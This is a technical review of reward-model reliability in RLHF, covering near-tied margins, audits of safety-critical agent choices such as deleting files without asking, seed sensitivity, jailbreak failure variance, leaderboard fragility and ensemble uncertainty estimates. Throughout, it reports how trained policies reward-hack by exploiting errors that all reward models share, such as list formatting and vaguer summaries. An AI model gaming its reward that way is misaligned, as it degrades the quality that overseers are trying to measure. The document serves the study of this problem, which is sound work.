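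The researchers' own reward models scored between 49.1 and 88.3, and the training data made a large difference. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. A model built on Tulu 3 8B gained much less from the combination, scoring 56.1 and 57.5 when trained on the datasets separately and 60.6 when trained on both. These figures come from the best run for each setup, so luck with settings and seeds may account for some of the differences.

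Ties scores correlated relatively weakly with performance in best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues point out that none of their downstream tests directly required the skill Ties measures. The Ties questions also have plainly right or wrong answers, so a high score is only limited evidence that the reward model will distinguish between asking before deleting files and deleting them at once.

### Judges that rate in whole numbers

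Developers often use a general language model as a judge and ask it to rate outputs from 1 to 10. If the judge can only answer in whole numbers, rounding can turn a small difference into an exact tie. For example, if it would rate two outputs 7.6 and 7.9 using decimals, both ratings round to 8. If it would rate them 7.4 and 7.7, the ratings round to 7 and 8, so the same gap of 0.3 becomes a full point.

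*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often evaluators of research ideas give two ideas the same score. Its benchmark includes pairs with one idea from a paper that a conference accepted and one from a paper it rejected, as well as pairs based on citations or expert choices, so one idea in each pair should be better. Language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same rating in more than 40% to 60% of cases. Reward models that output decimals tied far less often, and the two trained for the paper did so in about 1% of cases or fewer.

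They also counted near-ties, defined as differences below 0.1 after normalizing each evaluator's scores. Their own models had near-tie rates below 8%. This definition differs from one based on reward noise. If the normalized scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two scores drawn at random will differ by less than 0.1 about 5.6% of the time, so a rate of a few percent is to be expected for any evaluator with continuous scores.

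An evaluator that gives decimal scores can still be unreliable. On the pairs based on conference decisions, the general-purpose reward models preferred the accepted idea 48% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The best general language model acting as a judge reached 62.8%. The reward models' scores rarely tied, but the gaps between them carried almost no information about which idea was better on this task.

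Standard scoring rules also make ties hard to see. Xin and colleagues gave half a point for a tie, so an evaluator that ties on half the pairs and gets 70% of the others right has an accuracy of 60%, the same as one that never ties and is right 60% of the time. The two would behave differently during training, because the first gives no signal on half the pairs.

Malik and colleagues likewise found that language model judges tended to give several answers the same rating. This can help on the Ties subset, where a judge that gives every correct answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 gets a perfect score. But it does harm when the same judge gives an 8 both to an agent that asks before deleting files and to one that doesn't.

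### Auditing safety-critical choices

A developer can use these measurements to audit safety-critical choices, those where the undesired behavior would do serious or irreversible harm. The developer has to identify these choices from sources outside the reward model, such as past incidents or rules about actions an agent can't undo. Searching for small margins first would turn up many pairs of equally good summaries and miss serious choices that the reward model gets wrong by a large margin.

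For each choice, the developer writes prompts that vary the wording and the situation, then collects several examples of each behavior. The examples of the two behaviors should be similar in length, tone and success at the task. If the examples where the agent asks first also have clearer messages, the margin will partly measure clarity.

Real mistakes make a better test than artificial ones. While building their factual accuracy questions, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors made on instruction. They also found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. Taking the two behaviors being compared from the same language model keeps this bias from affecting the margin.

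The developer should then compare every desired output with every undesired one, as in the Ties test. Suppose three versions of asking first score 1.30, 1.25 and 1.10, and three versions of deleting at once score 1.20, 0.90 and 0.70. The average margin is 0.28, and the reward model orders eight of the nine pairs correctly. But the lowest-scoring version of asking, which is clumsily worded, scores 0.10 lower than the highest-scoring version of deleting, which is politely worded. If a policy produced only those two versions, it would learn to delete at once.

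A few control pairs show how large the reward margin can be between equally acceptable outputs. A safety margin smaller than most of these control margins deserves attention even if the reward model ranked the outputs correctly.

For each type of choice, the report should give the lowest margin, the 1st, 5th and 10th percentiles, and the median, all divided by the reward noise. It should also give the share of margins below zero and below twice the noise. If all the choices are combined, wide margins on requests for dangerous chemicals could hide near-ties in choices about deleting files.

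The lower percentiles matter most because they contain nearly all the pairs that retraining could reverse. For example, two reward models, each with a reward noise of 0.15, could both have a mean margin of 0.60 across 100 pairs. The first might have a margin of 0.60 on every pair, and the second a margin of 0.66 on 90 pairs and 0.06 on the other ten.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
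|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Mean margin | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median margin | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5th percentile | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Expected reversals after retraining | 0.003 | 3.4 |

The last row adds up Φ(−m/σ) over the pairs, assuming retrained margins are normally distributed around the measured ones. The second model looks equal or better on the first three measures, but retraining it would reverse about a thousand times as many choices. Raising a margin from 0.4 to 2 times the noise cuts the chance of a reversal from 34% to 2.3%, while raising it from 4 to 8 times the noise prevents almost no reversals because they are already rare. For a given average, spreading positive margins more unevenly always increases the expected number of reversals.

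Estimating the lower percentiles takes many prompts. With 100, the estimate of the 5th percentile depends mostly on the five or so prompts with the smallest margins. If the reward model orders the pair correctly on all 100, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures. The prompts also have to resemble the ones the agent will encounter.

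Some of the lowest margins are low partly by chance and will rise when the developer measures them again with a retrained model. Others will stay well below zero because the data or the criteria are wrong. The developer can rank the remaining near-ties by expected loss, Δ · Φ(−m/σ), where Δ is the damage a reversal would do. The developer can estimate Δ roughly, for example as the hours it would take to restore the lost files.

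## Sensitivity to random seeds and small data changes

An audit that divides each margin by the reward noise σ is only as accurate as the estimate of σ. Researchers have studied this noise by retraining reward models and policies with new seeds and by making small changes to the training data.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

The most complete measurement of seed sensitivity in reward models comes from Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five seeds for the later training. The models were versions of Google's T5 language model, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed set the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries and the other of chat replies, and the third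 scored whether a summary was consistent with its source.

Within each of the nine combinations of task and size, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, but they often disagreed about which output was best. The table shows how often two mid-sized summarization models picked the same summary out of n.

| Number of summaries | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
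|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 79% | 25% |
| 16 | 39% | 65% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 55% | 2% |

Larger models did not agree more often. With different pretraining seeds, the largest summarization models agreed on the best of 16 summaries 40% of the time, and the chat models agreed on the best of 16 replies 41% to 44% of the time, depending on their size.

The first row of the table allows a rough estimate of σ. Suppose that, over random pairs of summaries, each model's margin is the sum of a part that all the models share and an independent part that changes with the seeds, both normally distributed around zero. Two models then agree with probability

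1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between their margins. An agreement rate of 78% gives ρ = 0.77, so the seeds account for 23% of the variance in the margins. On these assumptions, the shared part is smaller than σ in about 40% of pairs, which makes near-ties common. When the pretraining seed stays the same, ρ rises to 0.94, so roughly 70% of the noise comes from pretraining. A developer who retrains only the last stage would miss most of it.

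Reward models also overrate the outputs they pick. When a mid-sized reward model for summarization picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.12 under that model but by only 1.56 under models with a different pretraining seed, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to one pretraining run.

The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Training had moved the policy toward summaries unlike those in the comparison data. An estimate of σ from before training may therefore be too low for the outputs the trained policy produces. (Combining the reward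 models into ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.)

Newer reward models also vary between training runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, starting from Gemma-2B-IT. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant that cancels in a margin. Some of the variance may come from differences in that constant, so 2 is not an estimate of σ.

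### Seeds and safety behavior

Studies of trained policies are closer to what users experience, but they mostly measure behavior rather than reward margins. They are therefore better evidence of how much policies vary than of why they vary.

The largest such study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), concerns refusals. The researchers started from one-billion-parameter models that others had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They safety-trained each model in two separate runs that differed only in the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. This training included DPO but no reinforcement learning. They then estimated how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests.

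Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984 between their per-request failure rates after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed and to 0.779 when the pretraining dataset differed too. The dataset mattered more for the overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples.

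Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The new models resembled the original and each other barely more than models trained with different seeds resemble one another. The two repeat runs differed only in small, unpredictable variations in how GPUs carry out calculations. A developer with a well-behaved model therefore has to keep its weights, because repeating the training with the same seed may produce a model that fails on different requests.

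When only the later training varies, average safety scores usually move by a few percentage points. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the success rate of harmful requests had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a larger difference in its most extreme case, where a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

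Decisions near the boundary between answering and refusing may be less stable than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for several refusal-training recipes. The rate of harmful responses differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, while the rate of needless refusals on one test differed by up to 8 points. Near-ties would produce this pattern if training rewarded answering and refusing about equally on harmless requests that look dangerous. But a rate close to zero also has less room to vary, so the pattern is weak evidence of near-ties.

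Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *Contextual Candour* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to withhold sensitive information from people who shouldn't see it. Three seeds gave leak rates of 4.6%, 6.3% and 7.3%. Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Removing the component for leaks lowered a broader score, ADR, from 90.5% to 64.6%, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.8 points.

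By contrast, the seed mattered more than the reward in *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models that decide whether to act or abstain and measured how much their behavior depended on their reasoning. Three seeds gave effects of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. Each run's effect was statistically significant by its own controls, so a researcher with only one accuracy-reward run could have confidently reported either sign.

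Three seeds are also too few to measure the spread well. If results are normally distributed across training runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate. With five runs, it still extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### Stable averages and unstable choices

Some reinforcement learning results are very repeatable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the performance three independent runs would eventually reach differed by no more than about 0.02. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of coding accuracy across three seeds was below 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

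These averages could hide many reversals. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, and on each one retraining has an independent 25% chance of making the undesired behavior the favorite. The average score is 75%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points between retrained models. Yet two of these models disagree on 37.5% of the prompts on average. The summarization reward models also had nearly equal accuracy but made different choices. A developer has to compare models prompt by prompt to find unstable choices.

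That comparison must also account for variation that occurs without retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models sometimes switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt several times. At temperature 1, where the model samples its words at random, 12% to 24% of prompts switched, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable word, 5% to 12% still switched, probably because of variation in GPU calculations and inconsistent judging.

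Small tests add more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the accuracy of unchanged models across 20 evaluation seeds. One of its math tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

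A change in behavior after a small edit to the reward or the data means little until someone has measured how much behavior varies when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared one run of each training recipe, which assumes that a second run would give the same score. It then varied only the seed and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted.

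### A slightly different reward and 200 missing prompts

Besides the theorems on policy jumps, Xu reports two experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general requests), each with its own reward model. Xu trained a baseline policy and two variants. For the first variant, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model and kept the data and the other reward models the same. For the second, Xu kept all the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

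Xu says both changes caused large shifts on safety and human-values benchmarks, but shows the scores only in a chart and does not state in the text how large the shifts were or how much the safety reward model changed. Both numbers are needed to test whether a small change in reward caused a disproportionate change in behavior.

Xu doesn't report repeating any of the three runs with another seed, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some or all of the shifts. If safety scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs (the top of the range in the sequential fine-tuning study), two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 2.4 points half the time and by more than 6.9 points one time in 20. Testing on several benchmarks makes a large difference on at least one of them more likely.

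There is some evidence against this explanation. Xu tried two software frameworks and got comparable training curves and final performance. Changing the framework would normally also change the random choices during training, so very large differences between runs should have been visible. But two runs could look comparable and still differ by several points.

Because the training setup used a weak KL penalty and group-normalized rewards, any near-ties between answering and refusing would also have had a strong influence on the model's behavior. Measuring the reward margins on the safety benchmarks before and after the modification would show whether the behaviors that changed had been nearly tied in reward.

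Removing prompts also usually changes which prompts end up in the same batch, and therefore which outputs the policy samples and learns from. Removing 200 prompts can thus act like changing the seed, even if nothing about those prompts matters. A fair control would remove 200 prompts at random, and both versions would need several runs. By a standard calculation, a developer would need 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points and the real difference is 2, they would need about 99 runs of each. Few developers could afford that many runs with a 72-billion-parameter model, but they could run the same test on a much smaller one.

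### Removing a handful of votes

For simpler Bradley-Terry models, researchers can calculate how much the result depends on each judgment. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each language model a single score. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

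Finding those two votes by trial and error would mean refitting the scores for about 1.7 billion possible pairs of votes, and larger sets are far more numerous. Huang and colleagues used an approximation instead:

1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and fit the scores.
2. Choose two models with close scores and calculate how quickly the gap between them would change if the weight of each vote fell slightly.
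3. Add up these effects for the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, as if each vote acted independently.
4. Remove those votes, refit the scores exactly, and check whether the order has changed.

Surprising votes tend to have the most influence. In a Bradley-Terry model, a vote pushes a competitor's score in proportion to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win. If a top competitor has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a win contributes 0.05, while a loss contributes −0.95.

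The two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena were both upsets. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, and one of them had lost to much weaker models on two programming questions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it favored the GPT-4 model's answer both times.

The other leaderboards were less fragile, as the table shows.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
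|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The last step refits the scores exactly, so every reversal in the table is real. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none does alone. A leaderboard that passes the check could therefore be more fragile than it looks.

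Small margins explain much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model in Chatbot Arena, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader, instead of 2. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, they had to drop 63. That is only about 0.1% of the votes, so the ranking was still not robust. MT-bench may have been more robust because it uses carefully written questions and, for its human votes, mostly expert judges.

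The test is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. But a gap that depends on two votes is also tiny compared with sampling noise. Suppose 5,000 votes between evenly matched models affect the gap equally. Each vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their total has a standard deviation of √5,000 × 0.5, or about 35 times the largest effect a single vote can have. A gap the size of two such effects is about 0.06 standard deviations, and a fresh sample of voters would reverse it about 48% of the time.

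How far this applies to reward models depends on how many judgments directly compare the same options. If 1,000 judges compared the two disk-space behaviors and 525 chose asking first, someone would have to remove 51 of those votes to reverse the majority. If only one judge compared them, removing that vote would leave no direct comparison, and the reward model would have to infer the order from other comparisons. All the comparisons train the same neural network weights, so the influence of each vote is harder to calculate than on a leaderboard.

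### Telling the causes apart

Retraining can reverse a choice for three reasons. The margin may be small while the reward noise is ordinary, as when judges are almost evenly split. The outputs may be unlike anything in the comparison data, which makes the reward noise large. Or the reward may stay the same while randomness in policy training leads to different behavior.

A near-tie can come from a small margin or a large σ, and the two need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons of unfamiliar outputs can reduce σ and may reveal a wide margin, but it won't widen a margin that is small because the judges disagree.

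Small margins seem to be the main cause of fragility in the leaderboard results, since fragility fell when close rivals were removed from the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed, which suggests that unfamiliar outputs were the cause. The sign change in *Why2Speak* suggests that policy training was the cause, because all three runs used the same reward for accuracy. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests a mechanism. Under GRPO, a policy learns from its own sampled answers, so runs with different seeds can produce different answers to the same prompts and receive different rewards. Xu's experiments are consistent with all three explanations.

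A crossed experiment would show whether the reversals come from noise in the reward model or from chance in policy training. Researchers would train five reward models on the same comparisons with different pretraining and training seeds, then train five policies on each reward model with different seeds. If reward noise causes the reversals, policies trained on the same reward model will behave alike and differ from those trained on other reward models. If chance in policy training causes them, policies trained on the same reward model will differ from one another about as much as from the rest.

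The theory also predicts that with σ = 0.15 and β = 0.05, the log odds of asking first would have a standard deviation of σ/β = 3 across policies fully trained on different reward models. If the standard deviation across policies trained on the same reward model is 0.5, reward noise accounts for about 97% of the total variance. Using the plain KL-penalized objective, without dividing by each group's standard deviation, would keep this prediction simple.

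Two further tests would distinguish the effect of small margins from that of unfamiliar outputs. In the first, researchers collect new comparisons of outputs like those the trained policies produce, then retrain the reward models with them. As a control, they retrain with the same number of added comparisons of unrelated outputs. In the second, they add a fixed bonus to the score for asking first and train the policies again. With m = 0.10 and σ = 0.15, a bonus of 0.20 should lower the share of reward models that favor deleting at once from 25% to 2.3%. If σ is actually 0.60 on the outputs the policy produces, the same bonus lowers the share only from 43% to 31%.

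| Test | Small margin | Unfamiliar outputs | Chance in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the policy on one fixed reward model | Little variation | Little variation | Large variation |
| Add comparisons of similar outputs | Margin stays small | Noise falls, and the margin may prove wide | Little change |
| Add a small bonus for the desired behavior | Reversals become rare | Many reversals remain | Reversals may become rarer |

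Researchers should measure the margins of all five reward models instead of only counting reversals, because even if retraining reverses a choice a quarter of the time, all five models will order it correctly about 24% of the time. They should also include some choices with wide margins on familiar outputs. If those reverse as often as the near-ties do, small margins don't explain the reversals.

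## Ensembles as detectors of low-margin regions

A developer who trains only one reward model can't tell whether a margin of 0.10 would have the same sign after retraining. The developer can measure this by training an ensemble, which is a set of reward models for the same task. The spread of their margins for a pair of outputs is an estimate of the reward noise σ for that pair.

### From five reward models to a flag

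1. Train K reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds, including different pretraining seeds if possible.
2. Score both outputs with every model and subtract, which gives K margins.
3. If the models' scales differ, divide each model's margins by its average within-prompt spread.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the K margins. With so few models, the sum of squared deviations should be divided by K − 1 instead of K.
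5. Flag the pair if the mean divided by the standard deviation is below a cutoff, such as 2.

Suppose five reward models score the disk-space agent as follows.

| Model | Asking first | Deleting at once | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.20 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |

The margins have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, a ratio of 0.7, so the developer flags the pair. If margins from retrained models are normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, a sixth model would give a higher score to deleting at once about 23% of the time.

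The scores for asking first have a standard deviation of 1.3, nearly ten times that of the margins. Most of this spread comes from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, so the detector has to use margins. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, warn that high variance across an ensemble may only mean the models have reached different but equivalent solutions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, notes that developers often overlook this problem.

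Even when the constants are comparable, looking at each score separately can exaggerate the uncertainty in the margin. *RewardUQ* gives each output a range of plausible rewards and calls a prediction confident only if the ranges for the two outputs don't overlap. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, but the two scores rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the margin is 0.4, ranges of one standard deviation either side of each score overlap, even though the margin is four times the standard deviation of the difference.

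Five models give only a rough estimate of the noise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%. For a pair with a true margin of 0.10 and a true σ of 0.15, five models would miss the near-tie about 6% of the time because their estimated ratio of margin to σ would be above 2. They would also mistake about 9% of pairs with a true ratio of 3 for near-ties. Ten models would miss the first pair's near-tie less than 1% of the time.

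### Small margins on which the models agree

If the five margins were 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, the mean would still be 0.10, but the standard deviation would be only 0.016. The ratio of mean to standard deviation would be more than 6, too high to trigger a flag, yet the agent in the earlier KL-penalty example would still delete files without asking 12% of the time. To catch such cases, a developer needs a second cutoff, for m/β.

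Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain. Disagreement between reward models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. When the models agree on a small margin, the cause is more likely to be evenly split judges or transcripts that don't show what is at stake. Developers can widen such a margin only by changing what they show the judges or what they ask them.

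### Grading a whole dataset

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble to grade the strength of every preference in a dataset. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the examples in a different order each time. For each training pair, they calculated each model's margin, which is the score of the answer the judge chose minus the score of the answer the judge rejected, and then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean margin, even though the models had trained on those pairs.

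Three of their examples show the range.

| Request | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running routine (both answers ask a similar question) | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| A singer's home address (the judge chose a refusal) | 9.16 | 0.99 | 9.3 |
| Advice on studying for a test (the label is probably wrong) | −5.86 | 0.75 | −7.8 |

The running routine, the near-tie, has the smallest standard deviation of the three. This was typical. When Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean margin, the standard deviation was stable in the middle and rose toward both ends. A detector based only on disagreement would therefore flag the request for the singer's address before the running routine, whose ratio is low only because its margin is tiny.

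To find out what the weakest preferences contribute, the researchers trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest mean margins produced models that did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. The next two, with means near zero, produced models that were about 50% accurate. The other tenths were much more useful, although the tenth with the strongest preferences wasn't the best.

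GPT-4's judgments on held-out pairs followed the same pattern. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest mean margins, 54.4% of pairs with mean margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest. GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, so this only partly confirms that the labels on the lowest-margin pairs were wrong.

Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training. Reward models trained with reversed or softened labels also led to steadier reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policies as more harmless. The improvement in helpfulness was smaller. (Some of these reward models also used a loss that asks for wider margins on stronger preferences.)

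Automatically reversing labels is risky where judges disagree for good reasons. If 40% of judges want the disk-space agent to ask before deleting, the ensemble may learn to favor deleting at once. Those judges' labels would then look like errors, and reversing them would turn them into votes for deletion. For safety-critical choices, a person should read the pair before anyone changes its label.

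### Combining the scores

An ensemble can also reduce the noise it measures. If the five models in the disk-space example make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average margin is 0.14/√5, or about 0.06. The average of five new models would then reverse the order about 5% of the time, compared with 23% for a single new model.

Models that share a pretraining run don't make independent errors. By the earlier estimate for summaries, roughly 70% of the reward noise comes from the pretraining seed. If so, averaging five models with the same pretraining seed would reduce the noise by only about 13%. Their disagreement would also reflect only about 55% of the full noise, so a margin of twice the noise would look like 3.7 times the noise and would not be flagged.

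Eisenstein and colleagues compared both kinds of ensemble with single reward models. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five models and picked the highest-scoring of 64 summaries or 32 chat replies. For the largest of their three reward model sizes, the table shows how often an even larger reward model preferred the selected output to one from the original policy.

| Reward model | Summaries | Chat replies |
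|---|---|---|
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five models, same pretraining seed, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A general language model used as the judge also preferred the ensembles' outputs, but it found more cases where reinforcement learning had made the policy worse.

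Eisenstein and colleagues tried other ways of combining the scores, including the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were small, and the plain mean was usually best or close to it. The more cautious rules were slightly better only for the smaller summarization models.

### Errors that all the models share

Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that every member made. In the chat data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five members produced a similar increase when used alone.

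The summarization policies had the same problem. Training for overall quality doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into a region where all the models make the same extrapolation error. The margins there may be large and consistent, so the ratio doesn't flag them.

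An audit of known choices can still catch some of these errors. If all five models prefer deleting at once, with a mean margin of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the ratio is −5, which is below the cutoff of 2, so the developer flags the pair. This works because the developer decided beforehand that asking first was the desired behavior. During ordinary training, no one has labeled the policy's new outputs, so a ratio of −5 looks just as reliable as a ratio of 5.

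### How well disagreement predicts mistakes

In an early test, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned an ensemble from one pretrained language model, varying the initial weights of the final layer and the sample of comparisons. They used it to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries for labeling, each time drawing 16 candidates at random and selecting the one on which the models disagreed most.

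To test whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judges with a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Later measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where researchers trained the reward models from scratch, choosing comparisons by disagreement had helped on about three-quarters of the tasks.

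Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, although the models in each of their ensembles also shared a pretrained model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure true quality directly, and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement. They trained five smaller reward models and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

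When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 outputs, true quality never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually declined with the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single model, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. Adding a fourth model to an ensemble of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

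The difference may be partly due to the tasks. Gleave and Irving used disagreement to find informative comparisons among ordinary summaries. Coste and colleagues used it to reject outputs selected for their high scores, where one model's unusual mistake is more likely to stand out. With noisy labels, the variance between their models grew by about 150% during reinforcement learning on their mean reward, but by only about 20% when the variance was penalized. Disagreement may help catch extreme errors even if it is a weak guide to ordinary ones.

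The artificial judges may also have made the problem easier, because randomly reversed labels don't give every model the same bias, whereas labels from human judges who like lists or long answers might. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of chat and summary quality and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers, so most methods reuse a single one. Ensemble members can be low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves more by giving each member its own final layer on a shared network, then taking the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) avoids an ensemble by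 estimating the uncertainty of an already trained reward model.

Another approach averages the members' weights into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member. As Hahami and colleagues point out, this loses the information in the members' disagreement. Weight averaging may make the reward more robust, but without that disagreement the model can't be used to flag low-margin regions.

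*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, a single model with parts of the input to its final layer randomly switched off, and a Bayesian final layer that calculates a range of plausible weights. Each method's score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset.

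The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the ensemble of small networks improved considerably when they started from a model trained to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns because they tended to be overconfident. The study did not train any policies, so it can't show which estimate best prevents reward hacking. Each method also starts from a single pretrained model, so its estimates leave out the noise from pretraining.

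Some newer methods predict a range directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model to output several quantiles of the reward, such as the values it expects the reward to exceed 25% or 75% of the time. It then uses held-out examples to set ranges that contain the observed reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is guaranteed for new outputs if they resemble the held-out examples, but reinforcement learning tends to break this assumption. A range for one output's reward also doesn't directly give the noise in a margin.

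### Penalizing uncertain rewards

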